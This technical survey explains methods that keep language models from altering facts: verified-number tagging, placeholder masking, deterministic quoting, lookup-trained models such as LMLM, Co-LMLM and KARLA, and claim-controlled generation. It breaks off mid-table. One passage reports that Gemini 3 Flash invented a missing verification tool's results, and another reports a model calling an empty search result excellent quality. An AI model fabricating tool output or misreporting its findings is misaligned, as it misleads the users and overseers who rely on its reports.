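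| Tolerance | It lies within a set distance of the stored value and has a word such as "about" beside it | "about 5.5" for 5.7, with a distance of 0.3 |

Solatorio's own example is the 5.7% growth of the Philippine economy in 2024. A model might write:

```
The economy grew by <claim id="clm_7ef6">6</claim>% in 2024.
```

If the policy permits rounding to whole numbers, the program marks the 6 as verified. If the model writes 5.7 without a tag, the number stays unverified even though it is correct, because the program has no claim to compare it with.

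The choice of policy matters more than this example suggests. Solatorio defines the rounding rule as

round(number shown) = round(number stored)

Taken literally, this rule also accepts a displayed value of 6.4%, because 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. To prevent this, an implementation would have to check that the displayed number is a whole number. The tolerance rule has a similar problem. If a policy allows a difference of 5%, any figure from 1.197 to 1.323 million passes for Norvale's 1.26 million. "About 1.20 million passengers in 2025" would then get a verified mark, even though it would show no growth for the year.

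Solatorio proves several properties of the checker. The most important is *soundness*, which means that if a number has a verified mark, some claim matches it under the policy. Another is that a number with no tag, an unknown identifier or a failed comparison never gets the mark. A model also cannot produce the mark by writing "verified" or a tick in its answer, because the display program works out each number's status itself. Making a policy stricter can remove marks but never add them. The proofs are only a sentence or two long because each property follows almost directly from how the checker works.

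None of these proofs covers the sentence around the number. Suppose a model writes that Norvale carried 1.20 million passengers in 2025 but attaches the identifier of the 2024 total. The program marks the number as verified because it matches its claim. The mark shows only that the value came from the fact store, not that it belongs in that sentence.

There is little evidence that the method works in practice. The paper shows only one conversation, in which the data service returned Philippine growth as 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69. The policy required an exact match, so the program displayed a warning beside a sensibly rounded number. In the same sentence, the model called the growth "projected", which the returned data did not support, but the program did not flag the word because it checks only numbers. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged a reasonable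 share of their numbers, but gives no figures. That share determines how useful the method is, because readers learn little if few numbers are marked.

Solatorio leaves calculated values to future work. Norvale's 5% growth would therefore appear without a mark, unless the data service calculated it and supplied it as a separate claim.

The World Bank has since used the method in Data360 Chat, which its *Data AI Chatbot* documentation describes as answering questions about development statistics and labeling numbers as verified or unverified. In the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, Solatorio explains that a link to the source would not be enough, because a model can cite the right dataset and still give the wrong figure.

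### Masking names while changing the style

Placeholders can also protect facts while software changes a model's style. *Activation steering* makes a model's writing more empathetic or more formal by changing the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. At one layer of the network, software adds the same adjustment for every token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is a direction associated with the desired style, and α sets the strength of the change. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, point out that this adjustment applies to names and order numbers as well as to matters of tone, and may corrupt them. Their remedy, *Defactualize-Steer-Rehydrate*, removes the facts first. In their example, a customer called Alex complains that order ORD-1234 is late:

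1. Software extracts the facts from the message and scores its confidence in each. There are six types: customer name, order number, product, issue, urgency and sentiment.
2. It replaces each fact with a placeholder for its type, such as CUSTOMER_NAME.
3. The model writes a reply to the masked message while the steering pushes it towards the requested style.
4. Software replaces each placeholder in the reply with the highest-scoring value of that type and deletes any placeholder it cannot fill.

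Shrivastava and colleagues tried this on 600 artificial customer messages, each answered in an empathetic and a formal style. They used six Llama models with between 1 and 13 billion weights. None of the 1,200 replies contained a leftover placeholder, but only 1.2% to 3.7% of the extracted facts appeared in them, depending on the model. Each message had about 7.5 facts, so even the best model included only about one fact in every three or four replies.

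These results are compatible because they measure different things. A placeholder can leak only if the model writes it and the software then fails to replace or delete it. A reply such as "We are sorry for the delay and will look into it" contains no placeholders, so none can leak, but it also omits Alex's name and order number. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the models mostly left the placeholders out. Deleting unfilled placeholders also keeps the leakage score at zero, but it leaves a gap in the sentence.

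The measure of facts conveyed is somewhat harsh, because it counts labels for urgency and sentiment, which a good reply would rarely repeat. But a reply with only the customer's name, order number and product would have scored about 40%. The experiment also penalized repeated tokens, which may have contributed to the result by making the model less likely to copy placeholders from its prompt.

In a separate comparison on 100 messages, one model conveyed 0.56% of the facts with masking and none with steering alone. The difference is statistically significant, but both figures are far too low for customer service. A system like this would need to check that the required placeholders are present before filling them, and have the model try again if any are missing. It would also need a different placeholder for each value. Otherwise, a customer who complained about two orders would see the same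 order number in both places.

### Quotations fetched by pointer

When the fact store is a collection of documents, the placeholder can stand for a whole passage. In 2024, Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a method called *deterministic quoting*:

1. Software divides the documents into passages of about a paragraph and gives each one a unique reference.
2. A search finds passages relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt with their references.
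3. The model writes an answer in which it quotes passages and gives their references.
4. Software discards the model's version of each quotation, looks up the reference and displays the original passage on a blue background. If the reference does not exist, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

The text on the blue background comes from the database, not the model, so the model cannot alter it. The model still writes the commentary around it.

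Invetech compared deterministic quoting with ordinary retrieval on 60 questions, using GPT-4:

| Measure | Ordinary retrieval | Deterministic quoting |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in the quoted passages | Not applicable | 0% |
| Hallucinations in the other text | 12% | 2% |
| Relevant quotation or data | 90% | 92% |
| Question answered | 83% | 88% |

The first row follows from the design. The fall from 12% to 2% is more interesting because the design doesn't prevent the model from inventing commentary. Perhaps a model restates facts less often when a quotation already contains them. But with 60 questions, the fall is from about seven answers to one. Invetech describes the results as preliminary and has not published the questions.

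AI companies now offer something similar as a standard feature. The programmer Simon Willison noted that deterministic quoting took complicated code to build, and that a citation feature from Anthropic handles the difficult parts. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, software splits a document into sentences, and the model writes its answer along with pointers to the sentences that support it. Software then turns each pointer into the quoted text and its location, such as a page number. Developers pay nothing for the quoted text as output, because the model does not write it. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers lead to real places in the supplied documents.

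A valid pointer does not guarantee that the source supports the claim. In Anthropic's example, the model answers "the grass is green" and the software attaches the source sentence "The grass is green." The quotation has hard separation, while the answer has only soft separation. If Norvale's annual report gave both passenger totals in one sentence, a model could write "passenger numbers grew by 6%" and point to that sentence, and the software would attach a genuine quotation to a false claim. The model can also leave out a pointer. Anthropic advises developers who extract data in this way to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. How well citations support claims is a separate question that arises for all free prose.

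The model may also choose an irrelevant quotation, as happened in about 8% of Invetech's answers. Handschuh and colleagues, whose design also lets a model select passages by identifier, call this "a fault of relevance, not of truth", since the reader can see the source's own words and judge whether they answer the question. This argument is reasonable when the passage is plainly off the subject, but weaker when the passage looks relevant and the text after it changes the meaning. If a guideline gives the usual dose of a drug in one paragraph and a lower dose for kidney patients in the next, quoting only the first paragraph, even exactly, could harm a patient with kidney disease.

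Handschuh and colleagues avoid false commentary by displaying only the passages selected from the source, but this means the system cannot combine or summarise them. If a question needs two facts from different pages, the reader has to put them together.

### Wrong fields and false connecting text

A placeholder can also point to the wrong field. One of the SymGen samples contains "He studied at" followed by a reference to the person's name, which the software would print as "He studied at Helmut Kaiser". A reader would spot that, but might not notice a 2024 total in a sentence about 2025. SymGen's accuracy of over 99% suggests that models seldom confuse fields when describing a basketball game. They make more mistakes when deciding which results matter and what they mean.

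*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with reports on statistical results. In one system, the *hybrid template*, a model read the results and chose what to put in a set of slots, and software wrote out those choices. The paper compared this system with free writing and with its own method, *claim-locked reporting*, in which software chooses the report's claims before the model starts writing. For each claim, the software fixes the source, the numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the text may express the claim. The software also prints the numbers, and the model writes only the connecting text.

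They ran each system several times on the same brain-imaging results and measured how far the numbers in the reports overlapped. They also checked 120 reports on clinical trials from each system by hand, to see whether any had turned an increase into a decrease or the reverse:

| System | Overlap of numbers between runs (brain imaging) | Reports with the direction reversed (clinical trials) |
|---|---|---|
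| Free writing | 32.3% | 12.0% |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 0% |

The percentages in the last column exclude a few reports that gave no clear direction. The hybrid template made the numbers more consistent, but it reversed the direction about as often as free writing did. Claim-locked reporting never reversed it, largely because software copied the direction from the trial data. Its high overlap also results from the design, and reports that overlap can all repeat the same mistake. The useful finding is the amount of variation that remained when software controlled the phrasing but the model chose the content.

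One of the brain-imaging results shows why filling a slot with the correct number may not be enough. The analysis found 10,041 brain connections that differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight, but only 8 remained after it also accounted for body mass index, the measure used to define those groups. A sentence presenting 10,041 as the effect of obesity would mislead, even though the number is correct. Claim-locked reporting keeps the two numbers together and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect". Experts in each new field have to anticipate such problems and write a rule for each one.

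Connecting text can be false even when every placeholder is right, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge. The SymGen sample about Helmut Kaiser describes him as "renowned" and refers to his "native language", but the record supports neither description. Visible signs of checking could make this worse, because Solatorio warns that users may take a verified mark on a number as a guarantee of the whole answer.

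Fan and colleagues asked four reviewers to count unsupported statements in matching extracts from the brain-imaging reports, without telling them which system had produced each one. The reviewers found an average of 1.65 in free writing, 2.33 with the hybrid template and 0.53 with claim-locked reporting. Deciding the claims in advance therefore reduced unsupported statements, although some remained in the sentences that the model still wrote. Having software phrase the results did not reduce them by itself.

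## Models trained to look facts up instead of storing them

Placeholders and number checks control what reaches the reader, but the model still stores its own version of many facts in its weights. Another approach changes the training so that a model learns how to write about birth dates, for example, without learning the dates themselves. Where a fact belongs, the model writes a *lookup*, a short query to a database, and software adds the result to the text before the model continues. Because the model has the value while it is still writing, it can fit the rest of the sentence to it, which isn't possible when a placeholder is filled afterwards.

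### Lookups beside the model's own figures

*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes DataGemma, a set of models connected to Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics. Google fine-tuned one model to look up statistics as it writes, without removing any facts from it. The training data was about 400 answers in which each statistic had a query in plain English beside it. The model learned to write its own figure together with a query, which software translates into a database search. If the search finds a figure, the reader can compare it with the model's.

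On 101 test questions, only 23 to 24% of the queries returned anything, mainly because Data Commons lacked the data. The returned figures were right about 58% of the time, compared with 5% for figures generated by a model with 7 billion weights and 17% for those from a model with 27 billion. However, the search often returned a related quantity instead of the one that belonged in the sentence.

The words around a figure could also be wrong. In one published answer, renewables provide "over 18.71 %" of the world's energy consumption, but the source gives 18.71%, so "over" has no support. In a second version of the system, software put whole tables from Data Commons into the prompt. The model then quoted about 99% of its numbers correctly, but roughly a quarter of the conclusions it drew from them were wrong or unsupported. For example, it treated a median age of 35 as evidence of a large population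 of young professionals and families.

### Leaving facts out of the training loss

DataGemma still learned facts in the ordinary way. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this with *Limited Memory Language Models* (LMLMs), which they trained from scratch on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They first had to mark the facts in that text:

1. GPT-4o annotates a small set of passages. For each fact, it writes a lookup with an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769).
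2. A second model helps to filter the lookups, removing those that are hard to predict from the preceding words. GPT-4o can see the whole passage, so its lookups sometimes depend on information that comes later.
3. A Llama model with 8 billion weights learns from the filtered examples and annotates the rest of the text.

The annotations also became the database, which holds 54.6 million triples, with 9.5 million entities and 8.5 million relation names. There are so many relation names because the annotating models generated new names as they annotated. A lookup therefore returns the entry closest in meaning to the query, or "unknown" if nothing is close enough.

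After annotation, a sentence about Napoleon contains the date twice:

> Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

| Part of the training text | What supplies it when the model is in use | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Model | Yes |
| The query (Napoleon, birth date) | Model | Yes |
| The first "August 15, 1769" | Database | No |
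| The second "August 15, 1769" | Model, copying the result | Yes |

The *loss* is the quantity that training tries to reduce. With a mask, it is

L = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for the returned value and 1 for nearly everything else. Suppose the model gives the year 1769 a probability of 1% from memory. In ordinary training, this adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss, and the main way to reduce it is to memorise the year. With the mask, the first "1769" adds nothing. The second adds only 0.01 if the model copies it with a probability of 99%. Training therefore rewards the model for writing the query and copying the result, and gives it little reason to memorise the date.

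Since the model writes the second date itself, this is soft separation. One of the paper's samples, a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, shows how this can go wrong. The model queried "Joined Club Year" and the database returned the name of a club, Kawasaki Frontale, but the model wrote "2013". A reader who saw the lookup beside the year might assume the year came from the database. The model also wrote, without a lookup, that Itakura played baseball as a child and switched to football after watching an exhibition match.

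### Perplexity and FActScore

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better. For a model with lookups, the result depends on what the calculation includes. Zhao and colleagues calculated it with perfect lookups, with the model's own lookups, and with an added penalty for writing each query. LMLMs had lower perplexity than ordinary models of the same size in every case, by an average of 1.98 points when they used their own lookups.

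Predictable text can still be false, so they also used *FActScore*, which measures factual precision in biographies. A language model splits each biography into short claims, such as "she was born in Leeds", and checks them against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia supports 12 of 30 claims, the score is 40%, before any penalty for a very short answer. Because the check uses Wikipedia rather than the tested model's database, a correct claim counts the same whether that model remembered it or looked it up.

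On 100 biographies, an ordinary model with 382 million weights scored 14.0, and an LMLM of the same size scored 31.9. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0. Switching off the LMLM's database reduced its score to 12.8, so the gain came from the lookups. The LMLM made slightly more claims per biography than the ordinary model, so its higher score did not come from making fewer claims. But Wikipedia did not support about two-thirds of its claims. Zhao and colleagues had also raised the probability of the markers that form a lookup, so the test does not show how often the model would have looked things up without that change.

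Restricting queries to existing database entries, using a prefix tree like the one in ReFactX, reduced the score from 31.9 to 23.5, perhaps because the database was too small for such a strict rule.

Facts in a database are easy to delete. In a test with invented authors, Zhao and colleagues removed the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting answers from those of a model that had never seen the deleted facts, and the model's other abilities did not get worse. Ordinary methods of making a model forget must change its weights, which often damages related knowledge.

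### Queries sent from the hidden state

A query such as "Joined Club Year" works only if the database has a similar label. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, do without labels by using the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the model has computed at a particular point in the text. Co-LMLM works as follows:

1. The model writes a marker that opens a fact.
2. Software compares the hidden state at that marker with the keys in a store. Each key is a hidden state from a place in the training text where a fact occurred, and its value is the wording of that fact.
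3. If the closest key is similar enough, software inserts its value and the model continues. Otherwise the model continues from memory.

The hidden states before two mentions of the same fact have to be similar, even if the sentences around them differ. A *contrastive loss* trains the model to produce such states. An annotating model first writes a question for each fact, such as "When was Stefan Gierowski born?" Training then moves the hidden state f before the fact closer to the hidden state q after its question, and further from those of other questions:

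loss for fact i = −log [exp(fᵢ · qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ / τ)]

The product f · q measures similarity and can be at most 1. The parameter τ, set to 0.07, magnifies small differences. If a fact has a similarity of 0.9 to its own question and 0.7 to the only other question, the fraction is about 0.95 and the loss 0.06. Feldman and colleagues average this loss with the one calculated the same way from questions to facts, then add 0.25 times the average to the masked loss. The model needs the questions only during training.

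The store holds about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion including a large collection of educational web pages. Smaller models trained on documents annotated by Gemini 3.1 Pro did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 5 checked a sample, judged 76% of the annotations fully correct, and found that they had missed 19 of 723 facts.

Feldman and colleagues compared models with 360 million weights on four tests. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, PopQA asks about obscure subjects, SimpleQA Verified has difficult questions with one short answer, and T-REx asks for the missing end of a factual statement. The table gives the percentage correct:

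| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with four Wikipedia passages in its prompt | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with the same kind of passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |
| Co-LMLM with its store switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |

Co-LMLM beat ordinary retrieval on obscure and difficult questions but did worse on the other two tests, and combining the two methods worked best on most tests. Co-LMLM's SimpleQA score is similar to GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This is impressive for such a small model, but SimpleQA is designed to test which facts a model has stored, and Co-LMLM could look them up.

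Most of the model's mistakes came from the search. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, it gave 45 wrong answers. In 32 cases it retrieved the wrong fact, in 12 it never looked up the fact it needed, and in only one case it retrieved the answer but failed to use it. When asked for the screenwriter of the film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, genre and director, but not the screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised the SimpleQA score to 27.6. On PopQA, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

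Forming a query from the hidden state is also fast, taking about 2 milliseconds compared with 29 for a similar model that writes its query as a question and scored only 7.5 on SimpleQA. But a person can read the retrieved text and not the query. Even less of the process is visible in *ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Its model looks up entries in a bank of a million short, readable ones inside its layers, but software does not insert any of them into the text, so a finished sentence has no visible link to its source.

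### A lookup for each relation in an existing database

LMLM and Co-LMLM build their stores from their training text, but an organisation that already has a trusted database needs a model that can use it. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models to query YAGO, a general knowledge base with 109 million facts, and PrimeKG, a medical one with 4 million.

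KARLA adds one token to the model's vocabulary for each relation, 99 for YAGO and 18 for PrimeKG. To give the population of Paris, the model writes the population token and then the subject, "Paris". Software works out which Paris this is, a task called *entity linking*. It finds the ten most similar entries in the knowledge base, and a small language model picks the one that fits the context. Software then inserts the population, along with a short description for the model to read. The model doesn't copy the value out again, so this is hard separation.

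If the knowledge base has several values, software picks one at random. That works for "Elvis Presley won the", because any of Presley's awards can follow. But if the model had written "Presley's first award was the", a random pick could make the sentence false.

When the knowledge base has no matching fact, software inserts a *failure token* and the model completes the sentence from memory. Crespin and colleagues made 10% of the lookups in the training text fail so that the model would learn to do this. The token at least marks which values did not come from the knowledge base, and a designer could use it to add a warning or remove the sentence.

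The table compares versions of the model with 4 billion weights. The PopQA questions are again about obscure subjects, and the biographies cover 100 people.

| Version | PopQA (% correct) | FActScore | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 23.4 | 24.2 | 39.1 |
| Model prompted to write lookups | 41.7 | 30.0 | 23.2 |
| Model with the subject's YAGO facts in its prompt | 56.2 | 56.8 | 32.9 |
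| KARLA | 80.9 | 58.9 | 41.2 |
| KARLA without the subject's description in its prompt | 67.0 | 39.1 | 40.3 |
| KARLA when every lookup fails | 24.7 | 33.8 | 39.5 |

The evidence for KARLA is strong on PopQA, where even its smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, got 78.6% right, compared with 27.3% for an ordinary model with 8 billion. The evidence is weaker on biographies. Crespin and colleagues write that KARLA beats putting the facts in the prompt, but their figures show this only for the 4-billion model. At the other three sizes, the prompt did as well or slightly better. KARLA did write more. At 4 billion weights, its scores imply about 24 supported and 17 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 19 and 14 for the model with facts in its prompt.

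Before KARLA starts writing, software adds a short description of each person or thing the user mentions to the prompt. Without these descriptions, the 4-billion-parameter version scored almost 20 points lower on FActScore, losing more than half of its advantage over the model alone. The improvement may therefore come partly from better-chosen lookups and partly from the model rewording the descriptions in its prompt.

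### Giving Bulgaria the facts about Slovakia

A model can answer correctly by looking a fact up or by remembering it. To tell the two apart, Crespin and colleagues took 400 entities in the knowledge base and replaced all the facts about each with those of another entity of the same type, so that Bulgaria, for example, had Slovakia's population and leader. They then asked 1,072 questions and counted an answer as correct if it matched the altered knowledge base.

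KARLA answered 96.1% of the questions correctly without further training, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary model of the same size that had the altered facts in its prompt. The difference was largest for the best-known quarter of the entities, where KARLA scored 95.6% and the ordinary model 77.8%. When the ordinary model's prompt gave a word for Slovaks as the name for Bulgaria's people, it still answered "Bulgarians". When the prompt gave 1 January 1993 as the date Bulgaria was created, it answered 1 January 1946, which isn't the real date either.

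This is the best evidence that KARLA takes its facts from the knowledge base. The comparison is a less fair test of the two designs, because KARLA was trained to use the knowledge base, while the ordinary model was not trained to follow its prompt. KARLA's remaining errors came mainly from choosing the wrong relation or entity, which hard separation does not prevent.

### Tools that a model is only told to use

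Most current systems add lookups without retraining the model. The prompt describes a *tool*, such as a search engine or database, and the model can write a command that calls it. The result goes back into the prompt, and the model writes the answer. The separation is soft because the model can ignore or reword the result, or never call the tool.

Crespin and colleagues tested the last of these problems by giving an ordinary model a prompt that listed all 99 YAGO relations and told it to write a query in place of each fact. Software inserted the results, so the model could not reword them. The model did fairly well on PopQA, where one query is enough. In biographies, it typically wrote a single query and then continued from memory.

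Stronger models can also skip a required lookup. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the instructions required a verification tool that was missing. Gemini 3 Flash invented the results without calling any tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was missing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue. A model that does call a tool may misread the result. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists such misreading among the reasons tool results and stored knowledge disagree.

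Training can teach a model when to call a tool, even if it doesn't change the model's stored facts. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which shares only its main title with the DataGemma paper, tested this on 200 questions that a model with 7 billion weights had failed five times from memory. Without tools, the model gave a wrong answer to 62% of them. Prompting it to use tools selectively reduced this to 41%, and a training method that evaluates each part of the model's work separately reduced it to 9%. The other 91% may include questions the model did not answer, as well as those it answered correctly.

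### What a model has to know before it can ask

A model cannot rely on a database for all its knowledge, because it needs some to write a query. Anyone who knows Paris is a city can guess it has a population. Crespin and colleagues contrast this with 9-hydroxyrisperidone, which is hard to query sensibly without knowing what kind of thing it is. This is probably one reason removing the description from KARLA's prompt lowered its PopQA score by 14 points.

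A tool for analysing factory data had a worse version of this problem. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes how a user asked Qwen3-32B about faults at "the bonding station". The model searched for a nonexistent station called BOND-1, and the database returned no rows. The model treated the empty result as an absence of faults and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later experiment, it invented 43% of the identifiers it used in 72 tool calls. Each search ran exactly as written, so checking the answer against the search result would not have revealed the mistake.

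KARLA's relation tokens prevent part of this, because the model cannot name a relation that the knowledge base lacks. When Crespin and colleagues let it write relation names freely, up to 11% of its queries used names that did not exist. KARLA can look up a person added to the knowledge base yesterday, but its list of relations is fixed, so a new kind of fact needs a new token and more training. In the paper's experiments, the models wrote almost no correct queries after 100 examples of each relation. Accuracy rose sharply at 500 examples and levelled off at about 1,000.

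A closed list also makes the model answer from memory more often, because it cannot request anything outside the list. On PopQA, KARLA's answers from memory were hardly better than those of the model alone. Yet none of these systems stops writing when a lookup fails.

### The claims between the lookups

Co-LMLM keeps some facts in its weights by design. Its annotation rules leave common knowledge unmarked, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because nobody would search for it. Editing the store therefore cannot correct these facts.

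KARLA's training leaves much more unmarked. In its two test collections, the knowledge base supplied 22% of the tokens for YAGO and 13% for PrimeKG. Many of the other tokens are ordinary grammar, but some make factual claims. GPT-5 mini wrote the training paragraphs from lists of facts, and the prompt for YAGO included the instruction "You SHOULD enrich the text with general world knowledge", along with an instruction not to mark anything it added.

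The paper illustrates this with a paragraph about the film director Giuseppe Tornatore. GPT-5 mini's example input has four facts: birthplace, birth date, occupation and an award. The resulting paragraph contains many more claims:

| Claim in the paragraph | In the supplied facts | Marked as a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Tornatore is a film director | Yes | Yes |
| Tornatore was born on May 27, 1956 in Bagheria | Yes | Yes |
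| Tornatore won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film | Yes | Yes |
| Tornatore is a screenwriter | No | Yes |
| Tornatore is Italian | No | No |
| Bagheria is a small town in Sicily | No | No |
| Tornatore worked in documentary television early on | No | No |
| Nostalgic, character-driven storytelling made Tornatore internationally known | No | No |
| The award was for *Cinema Paradiso* | No | No |

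The unmarked claims may well be true, but none of the four facts supports them. "Screenwriter" is a different kind of error, because it looks like a value from the knowledge base. An automatic check was supposed to reject marked values that did not match a supplied fact.

The mask covers only marked values, so the model still trains on unmarked claims as it does on any other wording, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. It may have stored the correct details of a famous director's early career. But it has also learned that biographies should mention an early career, so if it has no information about an obscure director's, it could invent one and place it between a birth date and an award that both came from the knowledge base.

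A stricter prompt reduces such additions but does not end them. For PrimeKG, Crespin and colleagues told GPT-5 mini not to introduce unsupported facts, mechanisms or causal claims. In their example, the supplied facts list an enzyme as the target of acetazolamide, a glaucoma drug. GPT-5 mini wrote that the drug "inhibits" the enzyme, and explained that reducing fluid production in the eye helps to lower the pressure there. Both additions are standard pharmacology, but neither is in the supplied facts, and the second is a mechanism of the kind the prompt prohibited.

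## Models that are shown the facts and told to add nothing

Many systems show a model the facts and tell it to add nothing, as Crespin and colleagues did for their medical training texts. This is the easiest kind of soft separation to build because it needs no templates, placeholders or lookups, but how well it works depends on how closely the model follows the instruction. Extra training can improve this, and a checker can catch some of the remaining errors.

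### Scoring a text claim by claim

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) turns the instruction into a task that software can score. The model receives a request, such as "Write a short biography", and a list of *verifiable claims*, short statements that a reader can check one at a time. In the *full* task, the text must contain all of these claims and no others. In the *partial* task, such as summarization, the model may leave claims out but may not add any.

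To score a text, GPT-4o mini splits it into claims and compares them with the supplied list:

precision = supported claims in the text / all claims in the text

recall = supplied claims that the text expresses / all supplied claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the list contains Norvale's two passenger totals and its fare rise. A model writes that Norvale carried 1.26 million passengers in 2025, raised fares by 4%, added summer sailings and was popular with tourists. The list supports two of these four claims, so precision is 50%. The output includes two of the three supplied claims, so recall is 67%, and F1 is 57%. The partial task counts only precision.

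He and colleagues define a statement as supported if it has the same meaning as one of the supplied claims. Taken literally, this is stricter than entailment. For example, "Passenger numbers rose" follows from the two totals together but doesn't mean the same thing as either one, so it would count as an addition.

### How often the models failed

The test has about 1,200 requests in eight groups, six for the full task and two for the partial task. The table gives averages across groups. A text is perfect if its F1 is 100% in the full task or its precision is 100% in the partial task.

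| Model | Full task: F1 | Full task: perfect texts | Partial task: precision | Partial task: perfect texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 3.7% | 73.6 | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.5 | 13.1% | 74.3 | 49.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4 | 16.3% | 86.2 | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 27.9% | 90.2 | 67.7% |
| PIC-LM, first training stage only | 81.9 | 11.7% | 87.6 | 57.8% |
| PIC-LM | 91.0 | 28.0% | 93.3 | 52.9% |

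About a third of GPT-4o's texts in the partial task contained at least one claim that the judge found unsupported. This task gives a better idea of how often models add claims than the full task, where a text also fails if it only leaves something out. He et al. therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that even the best models hallucinate in over 70% of their texts.

The share of perfect texts also depends heavily on length. GPT-4o had similar F1 scores on biographies with about 50 supplied claims (91.9) and simple explanations with about 12 (93.9), but 7.7% of the biographies were perfect, compared with 47.3% of the explanations. If a model and its judge together handled 97% of claims correctly, with independent errors, a text with 12 claims would pass 69% of the time and one with 50 claims only 22%. Some of the failures must therefore be the judge's mistakes.

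GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and newer models probably do better on this test. The task is easy, though. The supplied claims don't contradict each other, and in the full task they come from a finished answer to the same request, so the model has all the information required.

### Training on lists with missing claims

PIC-LM is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that He and colleagues trained to keep to the supplied claims. In the first stage, they fine-tuned it on existing requests and answers, with the claims from each answer or its source document added to the prompt. They kept only examples in which the answer matched the claims closely.

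The second stage teaches the model to prefer one answer over another:

1. Software removes some claims at random from an example's list.
2. The model from the first stage writes a new answer from the shorter list.
3. With the full list in the prompt, the original answer is the better one, because the new answer leaves claims out. With the shorter list, the new answer is the better one, because the original now contains unsupported claims.
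4. Software picks one of these two comparisons for each example, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

The same answer is therefore right with one list and wrong with the other, so the model has to use the list to succeed and can't rely on learning which answers sound good. This method also doesn't require people to mark unsupported claims.

Step 4 doesn't pick at random, since an answer that has lost essential claims may no longer respond to the request. Software measures this with a second model, which sees the request but not the claims:

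drop = σ((log p(end of original answer) − log p(end of new answer)) / L)

Here "end" means the last L tokens, for example 20, and σ scales the result to between 0 and 1. A high value suggests that the new answer fits the request much less well than the original. If the value is above a chosen threshold, software uses the comparison that favours the original answer.

Training raised a small open model's average F1 from 69.1 to 91.0 and its average precision from 73.6 to 93.3, slightly ahead of GPT-4o on both. On the partial task, the second stage raised average precision but lowered the share of perfect texts from 57.8% to 52.9%. Fewer claims were unsupported, but more texts contained at least one unsupported claim.

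A model could score perfectly by copying out the list. To check for this, He and colleagues had another model rate how well each text met the request, on a scale from 1 to 5. Copied lists averaged 2.01, the original Llama 3.75, and PIC-LM 3.92. PIC-LM also helped with ordinary retrieval, where the claims come from a search and may be repetitive or irrelevant. On ambiguous questions with several correct answers, it included 61.5% of those answers, compared with 52.5% for the original model.

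### When the facts look false

He et al. made one group of requests much harder than the rest by swapping the names in biographies of famous people. One request was for a biography of Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 fell from 83.5 with the right names to 23.7 with the wrong ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.0 to 74.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0 because it consistently refused to write the false biographies, which lowered its average in the table. PIC-LM scored 81.0, although its training included no deliberately false examples.

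This suggests that models follow the supplied facts less closely when those facts contradict what they learned in training. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested the idea on newer models and found almost no effect. They turned the answers to questions about local Czech and Slovak matters into sets of subject-relation-object triples. They then made a false version of most sets by swapping in other real names and values of the same type, and a fictional version with invented names. Each of the 2,847 sets has one to nine triples.

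Nine openly available models, from 1.7 billion weights to more than 100 billion, turned every set into a sentence or two in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The prompt included the instructions "Use ONLY the information given in the triples" and "Preserve all numbers, dates, and values exactly as given". Another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each text was to its triples, from 1 to 5:

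| Models | True facts | Fictional facts | False facts |
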